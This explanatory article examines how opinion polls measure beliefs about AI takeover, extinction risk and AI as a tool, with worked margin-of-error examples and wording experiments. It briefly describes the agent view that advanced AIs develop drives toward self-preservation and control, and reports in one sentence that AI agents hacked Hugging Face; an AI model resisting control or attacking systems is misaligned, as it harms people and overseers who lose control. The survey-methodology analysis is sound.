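# Robot takeover or useful tool: what the public and experts expect of AI, and how surveys measure it

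## What do "AI takeover" and "AI as a tool" mean in a survey?

Pollsters, especially in the United States, now regularly ask people what they think of artificial intelligence (AI). Some questions are about the software people already use at work or at home, and others are about what far more capable systems may do later, including escape human control. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173 Science Topline* (2025), a survey of 5,023 US adults, 50% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% felt more excited than concerned. It is less clear what the concerned half is worried about, because pollsters, journalists and respondents use the same few words for quite different things.

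### Takeover, extinction, misuse and lost jobs

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. Humans could go extinct as a result, or survive without any say over their future. Survey questions often combine these two outcomes. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes and criticises this wording. A researcher who answered 10% may have assigned nearly all or almost none of that probability to extinction.

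Misuse differs from takeover because a person does the harm, using AI as the means. Developers draw the same line in their safety documents. The framework of the South Korean company NAVER, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), puts "loss of control", meaning AI that severely disempowers the human species, in one category and the use of AI to develop biochemical weapons in another. One researcher who responded to O'Donovan and colleagues was not worried about rogue superintelligence, but was worried about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit. Job loss can happen without a rogue machine or a criminal if an employer finds software cheaper than workers.

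In everyday speech, "taking over" can mean any of these things, so people who use the phrase are not necessarily describing a loss of human control over the world. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), a poll in which 1,087 US adults spoke their answers, quotes a 38-year-old woman who had "already noticed AI taking over paying jobs". Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a schoolteacher who feared that AI was slowly taking over curiosity and critical thinking from children.

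Pew's staff had to sort such answers into categories. Among the 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high and were asked for their main reason, 9% gave an answer that Pew filed under AI taking over, 8% said there was no control over AI, 11% named bad uses by people and 9% named job loss. Since 57% of adults rated the risks as high, the 9% in the takeover category comes to roughly one adult in twenty. Even that figure is uncertain, because it depends on how staff sorted the answers. To illustrate worries about controlling AI, for example, Pew quotes a man in his sixties who thought society would regulate too slowly, which is a complaint about government at least as much as about machines.

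### Possible, likely, near, worrying, important

People can hold at least five separate attitudes to the same takeover outcome, and headline writers tend to merge them. A person may think a takeover is possible, think it is likely, think it is near, worry about it, or rank it above other problems. Anyone who thinks it likely must also think it possible, but otherwise a person can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can be very worried, much as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. A person who thinks a takeover is likely in two hundred years may not worry at all, and a worried voter may still care more about rent. Survey researchers use the word "salience" for how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues.

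In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) restates this as 73% believing there is a risk. That is a fair reading if "a risk" means a possibility, since few people worry about what they think is impossible. But Quinnipiac did not ask how likely the threat was or when it might come, so the 73% does not measure either.

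The headline of Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, does not match the findings it describes. The article, published in The Argument, a US magazine that runs its own polls, reports on voters who called extinction from AI likely, which is a stronger claim than "could". These voters also left AI out of their top two issues, which does not mean they don't care about it.

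### Tools, agents and holistic decisions

The tool view is that AI has no goals of its own and stays under its users' control. The agent view is that advanced AI will pursue its own goals and may resist control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about versions of both views, and their answers tended to cluster around one or the other. The tool statements were that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The agent statement was that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

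These are beliefs about what AI is or will become. They differ from the everyday remark that a chatbot is a useful tool, because even a firm believer in the agent view could say that about today's products. They also differ from preferences about which tasks people and AI should do. Slingshot's respondents, asked about AI that processes targeting data in a war, distinguished AI as an analytical tool from AI as a decision-maker. A person can want AI limited to analysis because it is a mere tool without judgement, or because it might turn out to be more than a tool.

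To make a holistic decision is to weigh a whole person or situation, including facts that are hard to score, without a fixed formula. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asks whether AI should make "the final call" without human supervision in five common candidates for such decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. The final decision here is the binding choice, as distinct from the advice or analysis that informs it.

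### How a respondent arrives at an answer

Few people already have a probability of AI takeover in mind, so most have to form an answer on the spot. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four steps.

Suppose the question is how likely AI is to take over. The respondent first interprets it, and may take it to be about jobs, governments or killer robots. They then recall some of their relevant beliefs, feelings and images, favouring whatever comes to mind most easily over what matters most. (One woman in Slingshot's poll, asked about AI in war, immediately brought up Hollywood films, where "it never ends well".) Next, they weigh what they have recalled and form a judgement. Finally, they fit that judgement to one of the options on offer. Someone who privately thinks there is "maybe one chance in five"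 must decide whether that counts as "somewhat likely" or "not very likely". People may also adjust their answer at this stage to agree with what they said earlier or to sound respectable.

Survey answers can depend heavily on how respondents interpret the question, as an experiment by Tourangeau and Rasinski in the 1980s showed. They asked people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% were in favour and 62.5% said they didn't know. Support was 27.5% among respondents who had just answered a block of questions about inflation. Nobody had told them that the bill had anything to do with inflation, but they seem to have inferred it from the earlier questions. When the researchers scattered the same inflation questions through the questionnaire, support was only 8.8%. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue,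 the earlier questions had no effect when the wording made clear what the issue was.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the University of Pennsylvania, 43% of US adults had heard a great deal or a lot about AI, and 24% had heard a little or nothing. But people who have heard about AI may not have thought about who might control the world in 2060, and even broad opinions about AI are only moderately settled. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in the spring and summer of 2026. Their two answers on whether AI's impact on the country would be good or bad correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the spring answer didn't help predict the summer one. The share expecting a negative impact changed little, from 41.9% to 39.5%. Some individual answers must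 have changed because people changed their minds, and some probably changed because people answer such questions loosely, but we can't separate the two using the correlation.

The four-step account leaves out motivation. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) found the account still useful but recommended supplementing it with work on "satisficing", the habit of settling for an answer that is good enough, and on the social side of being questioned. A bored respondent who has never considered AI takeover has good reason to take cues from the question. Its wording can change what the respondent thinks the topic is, which memories come to mind, what standard of comparison applies and which answers are available. Because few people have settled opinions on the subject, the wording can influence their answers a great deal.

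### Who answers

Results also depend on the sample. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, so each person's chance of selection is known. The survey firm SSRS recruits Annenberg's panel by inviting people at random US household addresses to join. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for rewards, or who clicked on an advertisement.

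People selected at random for a survey can still choose not to answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Institutions of Democracy Panel March 2025 Judicial Study Methodology Report* (2025) describes an earlier wave in which SSRS invited 2,678 panel members and 1,617 completed the survey. If those who answer hold different views from those who don't, the results have nonresponse bias.

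Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting. In the March 2025 survey, 51.8% of Annenberg's respondents had a college degree, against 35.9% of adult citizens. If education were the only trait weighted, each graduate would count as about 0.69 of a person (35.9/51.8). People whose education ended with high school made up 15.5% of respondents and 28.9% of citizens, so each would count as about 1.87. In practice, SSRS balances many traits at once. But weighting corrects only the imbalances the pollster knows about. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to take surveys within every age and education group, the pollster can't detect that from the weights.

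Opt-in samples are less accurate on questions whose answers can be checked. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers to one questionnaire, given in 2021 to six online samples of about 5,000 adults each, with 28 benchmarks drawn mostly from government data. The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability-based panels. Much of the extra error seemed to come from "bogus respondents" who say yes to nearly anything. Of the opt-in respondents, 8% answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels. Careless yeses inflate the apparent support for any belief that few people hold, which matters for questions about AI takeover. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison for such reasons.

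Enns and Marshall (2026) dispute this ranking in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that a random starting point no longer signals accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample, while Pew runs one of the panels that did well in its own test. Some of Pew's data support their argument. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the three opt-in samples came within a point. Some polls also mix the two kinds of sample. The Argument's *How our surveys work* explains that Verasight finds the magazine's respondents through random text messages, random addresses and online targeting.

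### The margin of error

A random sample will differ from the population by luck alone. The margin of error says by how much, and for a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. The factor 1.96 widens it so that, over many repeated samples, the range would contain the true share about 95 times in 100.

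In The Argument's poll, 27% of 3,008 voters called human extinction from AI likely. With p = 0.27, p(1−p) is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.1971. Dividing by 3,008 and taking the square root gives 0.0081, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0159. The margin of error is therefore about ±1.6 percentage points, a range of 25.4% to 28.6%.

This margin of error is too small for a weighted poll, because the effective sample size is smaller than n when some respondents count for more than others. The design effect measures the resulting loss of precision. Annenberg's 2025 report gives the formula as n∑w²/(∑w)², where w is each respondent's weight. The design effect is 1 if all weights are equal, and 1.25 if half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and half has a weight of 1.5. The corrected margin is the original margin multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

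The first batch of interviews in Annenberg's 2026 survey had 652 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for p = 0.5, where it is largest. Without the design effect, that margin would be ±3.8 points. Multiplying it by √1.67, or 1.29, gives about ±5, in line with the ±4.97 that Annenberg published. The sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 390 people. Langer Research, a US polling firm, warns that many published polls leave out the design effect.

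A margin of sampling error has no proper basis for opt-in samples, because nobody knows anyone's chance of selection. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), states that the margin does not apply to them. Pollsters still report one. For example, AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives a margin of ±4.2 points for a poll of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels.

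Even for a perfect random sample, the margin of error does not cover errors that come from wording. ABC News' *Sampling Error* lists question wording, question order and answer categories among the sources of error that no one can quantify from the sample. Elections give some idea of how large the errors outside the margin can be, because polls can be compared with the actual result. A contributor to *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026), a discussion among statisticians, recalls research by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues that put the true error of polls at about double what the simple formula implies. No such check exists for a question about AI takeover. The ±1.6 points around The Argument's 27% cover only random sampling error, not the effect of the question's wording.

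## How many people expect AI to take over, and how soon?

About three-quarters of Americans accept that AI could threaten human survival, and about a quarter of US voters think it likely that AI will drive humanity extinct. Pollsters ask far more often about extinction than about the other kind of takeover, in which people survive but lose control for good, so those who expect this outcome have no obvious way to say so in most of these polls. Pollsters also tend to leave out the date, so they have measured how many people expect a takeover much better than how soon people expect it.

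### How many see a risk

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state outlet. Sputnik would be a weak source on its own, but its figures for the higher risk levels match the Tribune's. Taken together, the two reports show that 78% saw some risk and 15% gave no answer.

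The 63% did not all expect AI to destroy humanity. In ordinary speech, the size of a risk depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how probable it is, so a small chance of extinction may well count as a significant risk. "Almost certain" is the only answer offered that is plainly about probability. One in six Americans chose it, which is striking, but careless clicking tends to inflate results of this kind.

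The published margin of ±2.2 points doesn't address that problem. It also doesn't account for weighting, since it is exactly what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people.

In the same poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted to continue for the sake of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but did not back a pause. Sputnik also reports that 37% would accept risk to keep the United States ahead of other countries, while 43% would accept falling behind to make the systems safer.

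In July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans already believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which surveyed 1,001 people. Even more, 86%, thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The 2023 and 2026 questions differ too much to show a trend, but a large majority accepted the possibility both times.

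### How many are worried, and how many think it likely

Polls differ more on how many people are worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest share, from September 2026, with 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Another 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% "not concerned at all". About half a year earlier, the polling firm YouGov found 41% concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race on Earth, including 14% who were very concerned, and 45% not concerned.

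Several differences between the polls could explain that gap. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, a much stronger claim. Quinnipiac interviewed people after a summer of alarming news, and YouGov interviewed them between 18 February and 1 March. YouGov also drew its 2,177 adult citizens from an opt-in panel. We can't tell from the two results alone how much each difference contributed.

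YouGov's question also didn't name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. When YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. So the 41% is a poor estimate of how many people fear AI in particular.

An earlier YouGov survey, from late 2024, did name AI. It found that 36% of 1,110 US adults were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publication for marketers. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, the share was 49%. This suggests that ignorance isn't the only reason people are afraid, although people rated their own knowledge, and frightened people may read more about AI. In the survey of early 2026, experience in the technology industry made little difference to concern. Of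 those who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were concerned about a technology ending the human race. They were more likely than the public to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), so the main difference was that more of them had an opinion.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll that found most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This question is closer to the idea of AI escaping control than Quinnipiac's, because it specifies that the AI acts by itself. But it also covers harms far short of extinction, such as a trading program ruining a few thousand savers.

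Far fewer people call extinction likely. In The Argument's poll of early summer 2026, which Jain reported, 27% of registered voters did. Public First's figure of 17% for "almost certain" is consistent with that, since anyone who thinks an outcome is almost certain should also think it likely. The table compares the main results.

| Attitude | Poll and dates | Who answered | Question | Result | Source |
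|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | July 2023 | 1,001 people in the US | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | Yes: three in four in each party | Axios |
| Possibility | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% small, 7% none | The Express Tribune, Sputnik |
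| Concern | YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 36% concerned | MarketingProfs |
| Concern | YouGov, 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 41% concerned, 45% not | YouGov |
| Concern | CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry | CBS News |
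| Concern | Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not | Quinnipiac University |
| Likelihood | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |

More people want AI kept under control than hold any of these fears, except possibly the vaguest. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This doesn't mean that eight in ten expect a takeover, since people can want a safeguard against something they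 think is unlikely.

### How soon

These polls don't measure how soon people expect AI to cause human extinction, because their questions set no deadline. Politico's pollster asked about AI eventually destroying humanity, Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems", and YouGov gave no time frame. Someone who expects extinction in 2029 could give the same answers as someone who expects it in 2400.

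To find out how soon people expect a takeover, a pollster would need to ask how likely they think it is by several different dates. A question about "someday" measures only how likely they think it is to ever happen. Suppose two people both put that chance at 30%, but one puts the chance of a takeover by 2030 at 25% and the other puts it at 1%. The first person thinks nearly all the danger is in the next few years. The two would presumably want very different things from their government this year, but they would give the same answer to the "someday" question.

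Polls that give no date still set an upper limit on how many people expect AI to wipe out humanity soon. Anyone who thinks this will probably happen within ten years must also think it will probably happen at some point. If 27% of voters called extinction likely in June 2026, then no more than 27% could consistently have called it likely within ten years. The true share was probably well below that, since some of the 27% must have had a later date in mind. The limit applies only to extinction, and more people may expect a takeover that humans survive.

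Pollsters have asked more directly when very capable AI will arrive. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults through text messages and an online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), has a chapter on timelines and probability.

The sponsor has an interest in the public taking such systems seriously, so the survey's design deserves a close look, including the order of the questions. Bryson Gillette's report presents the benefits and risks of advanced AI before the timeline. If the interviews ran in that order, respondents had just been thinking about powerful AI when they estimated its arrival.

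We can't infer when people expect an AI takeover from when they expect superhuman AI. When YouGov asked Americans in early 2026 whether any technology will become more intelligent than people, 19% said this had already happened, 46% thought it likely to happen eventually, and 23% thought it unlikely. Those who said it had already happened evidently don't think greater intelligence leads to a takeover straight away, unless they believe a takeover has happened too. In total, 65% thought smarter-than-human technology was already here or likely to come, but only 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, so at least 24% believed this without having that concern.

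### Did the events of 2026 change people's minds?

By September 2026 Americans had heard a lot of worrying news about AI. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had called for slower development, and two Anthropic employees had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. These events may explain that month's high poll figures. To check, we need results from the same pollster asking the same question before and after them.

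Quinnipiac has such a question, though it is about a milder outcome. It asks whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good (Quinnipiac University, 2025). The figures were 55% and 34% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), and 53% and 34% in September. The public therefore became more pessimistic before the summer.

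Chance could easily account for the small drop between March and September. For two independent random samples, the margin of error on the difference between their results is

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin for 55% and 53% would be about 4.4 points, and somewhat more after weighting. The two-point drop is well inside that range and the eleven-point rise of the year before is well outside it.

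However, questions about daily life may miss the effect of a hack or a warning about extinction. A nurse who read about the attack on Hugging Face might become much more worried about 2040 and still expect the scheduling software at work to be mildly useful tomorrow. The steady answers on daily harm are therefore weak evidence that fear of a takeover also held steady. The survival question would be a better test, but it may have been new in September, in which case there is no earlier figure to compare with the 73%.

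YouGov has asked for longer about AI causing the end of the human race. In a 2025 article, it reported that the share of Americans concerned about this had risen since March of that year, so at least part of the rise again came before the events of summer 2026.

According to Gallup (2026), Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults.

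Several signs point to a further increase in September. YouGov polled Americans for The Economist on 18–21 September and headlined its write-up *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The rise may last, but a poll taken within days of dramatic news can also pick up a temporary reaction, and it would take several more polls to tell which this is.

Support for slowing AI development looks much the same as it did three years ago. In July 2023, 72% of those polled for Axios preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In September 2026, Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, and 77% chose either slowing down (47%) or stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30%). In the AP-NORC poll, published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The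 AP-NORC figure is lower, but people can accept the current pace and still want more caution about future development.

### A political divide

The clearest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more worried that AI will end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the latest poll, from 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise.

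Other polls from 2026 show the same divide. In the poll for Politico, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap is wider for more alarmed answers. In the Economist survey, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

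Liberals became more worried between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives' answers barely changed. President Trump has played down the danger, which doesn't seem to have made conservatives less worried but may have kept them from becoming more so. Or perhaps liberals have come to distrust AI because they distrust the government overseeing it. Results from only two years fit both explanations, and they can't separate the president's effect from that of the hack, the warnings or anything else that happened in between.

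### Outside the United States

The results so far are all American, and there is no good reason to assume they hold in other countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings about the technology, suggests that British opinion shifted in the same direction in September 2026. But "the impact of AI" includes jobs, schools and much else, so Britons may have become more worried about it without becoming more afraid of a takeover.

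YouGov also asked people in Britain, in a daily question on 10 September, whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". "Realistic" means more than possible but less than likely, so the question falls somewhere between Politico's and The Argument's. This difference in wording could by itself produce a difference between British and American answers.

Surveys about regulation are an even less direct guide to whether people expect AI to take over. In a study the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023, 71% of people across 17 major countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and in a separate survey 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations around its use, Axios reported. People may want rules for AI because they fear losing control of it, but they may equally be worried about fraud, privacy or their jobs.

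## How much do wording and answer options change the result?

Some changes of wording have no detectable effect on what people say about AI, while others come with enormous differences. In one study, people gave much the same answers whether they had read about AI in human-like or plain terms. In another, people's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million after researchers showed them examples of rare events and changed the answer format. Researchers can measure the effect of wording alone only if they keep everything else the same, and two separate polls almost always differ in other ways.

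### Comparing polls and running experiments

Quinnipiac's poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, compared with 41% in YouGov's. The gap could come from the wording, the samples or the dates. It could also come from the earlier questions in each survey, as with the Monetary Control Bill.

In a randomised wording experiment, a pollster randomly assigns each respondent in one sample to one of two versions of a question. Both groups answer in the same week and after the same earlier questions, and people who fear AI are equally likely to be in either group, so any gap between the groups must come from the wording or from chance. Pew Research Center (2026) could run such an experiment in its June 2026 questionnaire on AI because it randomly assigned each panel member to Form 1 or Form 2 and weighted each form separately.

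Luck still matters, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose 500 people get each version, and 50% call an AI takeover likely under the first wording and 40% under the second. The difference is 10 points. Its standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.4 × 0.6/500) = √0.00098 ≈ 0.0313

or about 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 6.1, so the 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 16.1 points. Zero lies outside it, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the wording might matter a little or a great deal. Weighting makes the interval wider still. With the design effect of 1.67 from Annenberg's first batch of interviews, it would run from about 2 to 18 points. To measure the effect to within 3 points, the pollster would need roughly 2,100 people for each version even before weighting.

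If rewording a question clearly changes the answers in an experiment, that doesn't always mean people are inconsistent, because the new wording may also change the meaning. In a strict framing effect, both versions contain the same information. A 5% chance of death is the same as a 1 in 20 chance, so a patient who accepts one and refuses the other has reacted to the presentation. But "AI could end humanity" and "AI will end humanity" are different claims, so someone can consistently accept the first and reject the second.

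Many apparent contradictions between polls arise because the polls asked different questions. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a post on the blog secondraven, contrasts two results from 2025. When the polling firm Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, Americans split almost evenly. When Pew asked how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, far more were concerned than excited. The same person could contribute to both results if she likes the translation app on her phone but dislikes finding AI in her child's homework.

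### The middle option

Roser's comparison of answer options is the most useful because he kept only US surveys with probability samples. The five surveys are all from 2026 and had between 1,320 and 3,488 respondents each. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited". Quinnipiac University offered no middle option when it asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.

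The negative shares are nearly the same, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. Most people in Pew's middle group may lean positive and say so when pressed, but the two questions also differ in subject. Pew asked how people feel about AI's spread, and Quinnipiac asked them to predict its effect on their own lives. A person can expect AI to do a little more good than harm in their own life and still feel uneasy about where it is going.

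If Pew had removed the middle option and all of the 37% who chose it had picked "more excited" instead, the excited share would have been 46%, still below the 52% who were more concerned. However the middle group split, the result would not have reversed, provided that the people who had already taken a side kept their answers. The claim that only 9% of Americans are positive about AI, however, depends on leaving the middle group out.

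In an August 2026 questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) randomized the order of the two one-sided answers but always put "equally concerned and excited" last. People answering online could leave the question blank but had no "don't know" option. Those who chose this middle answer may therefore include some people with strong mixed feelings and others who have hardly thought about AI.

The label on the middle option may matter too. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January survey of 1,133 adult citizens, 18% expected the effects of AI on society to be "neither positive nor negative". That label suits people who expect no clear effect either way, but it poorly describes people who are both thrilled and frightened. People with a slight leaning could choose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative" instead. Overall, 26% gave a positive answer (6% very and 20% somewhat). The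 smaller middle group could result from the label, the milder alternatives, the question itself or YouGov's opt-in sample.

Surveys can also avoid forcing people into one camp by letting them choose several answers. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), which did this in the spring, 54% of 1,099 adult citizens described themselves as cautious about advances in AI, 47% as concerned and 38% as sceptical. A cautious person who isn't especially worried might well choose "more concerned than excited" in Pew's survey for lack of a better option. Pew's 52% is therefore a good measure of which way people lean, but not of how alarmed they are.

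Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys. Gallup and Pew each found that only 9% of answers were positive. In the Ipsos survey, where people could choose extreme answers, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

### "Could", "will" and "if"

Among the same people, at least as many should agree that something "could" happen as that it "will" happen. The difference is made up of people who see a danger but don't expect it to happen. This group may be large for AI takeover, because many people have no firm view of how likely it is.

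Survey questions about control are often worded with more than one hedge. One statement in a 2026 experiment, described below, was that once AI is advanced enough, people "may no longer be able to" switch it off. A respondent who puts the chance of this at 1% could reasonably agree, since 1% is enough for "may". So could a respondent who doubts that AI will ever be that advanced. If 60% of a sample agreed, it would therefore be wrong to report that 60% of people expect to lose control of AI.

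Researchers can also ask how likely an outcome is if nobody intervenes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They asked how likely "unimpeded" AI development was to result in extinction or severe disempowerment, and matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

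The condition can change the number a great deal without any change in the underlying belief. Suppose a woman in the audience puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if nobody restrains AI development and at 4% if governments do. She also thinks governments have a 75% chance of acting. Her overall probability is

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4% = 13%

A reporter who quotes the respondent's 40% but leaves out the word "unimpeded" makes her estimate look three times as high as it is. The respondent might also overlook the word and answer 13%. Researchers can't tell which respondents overlooked it unless they ask.

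### Agreeing with statements

Many pollsters read out a statement and ask people whether they agree. According to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* (2024), people who have no opinion, or who are confused or unsure, tend to answer such questions positively. This tendency, called acquiescence, should be a particular problem in questions about AI takeover, because so many people form a view on the spot.

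Two polls about jobs give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In December 2025, the Tech Oversight Project, a US group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters whether they agreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69% agreed, about 20% disagreed and 11% had no opinion. CBS News (2026) used more balanced wording in May, asking 2,064 adults whether AI would increase the number of jobs, decrease it or have no effect. 65% said decrease, 18% increase and 17% no effect.

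CBS reported no "don't know" answers, so a fairer comparison leaves out the 11% with no opinion in the agree-or-disagree poll. Of the rest, 78% agreed, 13 points above the CBS figure. If we include those with no opinion, the gap is only 4 points. Acquiescence could explain some of the 13-point gap, as could the five months between the polls or differences between voters and adults in general. Most people in both polls expected fewer jobs, so the format doesn't change the main result on this familiar subject.

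A pollster could measure acquiescence about takeover by splitting a sample at random and reversing the statement for one half. Suppose 60% of one half agree that "AI will escape human control", and 55% of the other half agree that "humans will keep control of AI". The two statements can't both be true, yet the shares add up to 115%. Because the split was random, this suggests that about 15% of people, and possibly more, would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. Averaging the 60% who agreed with the first statement and the 45% who did not agree with the second would give a better estimate than either figure on its own, though still a rough one.

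### Robots, algorithms and computer programs

A pollster's choice between "AI" and "computer program" affects how controllable the system sounds. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* with 397 English speakers, most of them in the United Kingdom. The researchers showed each participant one of ten terms at random, without describing the system, and asked them to rate statements about it, such as whether humans can control it and whether it has intentions.

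People rated "computer", "computer program" and "robot" as more controllable than "artificial intelligence". The result for robots is surprising because the researchers had suggested beforehand that a robot might seem more autonomous. Participants also rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. The choice of term accounted for 14% of the variation in each rating. That is a substantial effect for a single noun, although most of the variation came from differences between people and other causes.

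The term used for the system made no detectable difference when participants rated how well it would do thirteen tasks compared with a human, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Ratings for the other nine terms did not differ significantly from those for "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that people comparing a machine with a person may treat every term as meaning "not a human".

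In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a decision-maker either assigned a factory worker a machine to check or evaluated an employee from recorded calls. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system given one of six names. Overall, people trusted the system more when it was called an algorithm, a robot or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called artificial intelligence. For evaluating an employee, though, they rated the human manager as fairer and more trustworthy than the system, whatever it was called.

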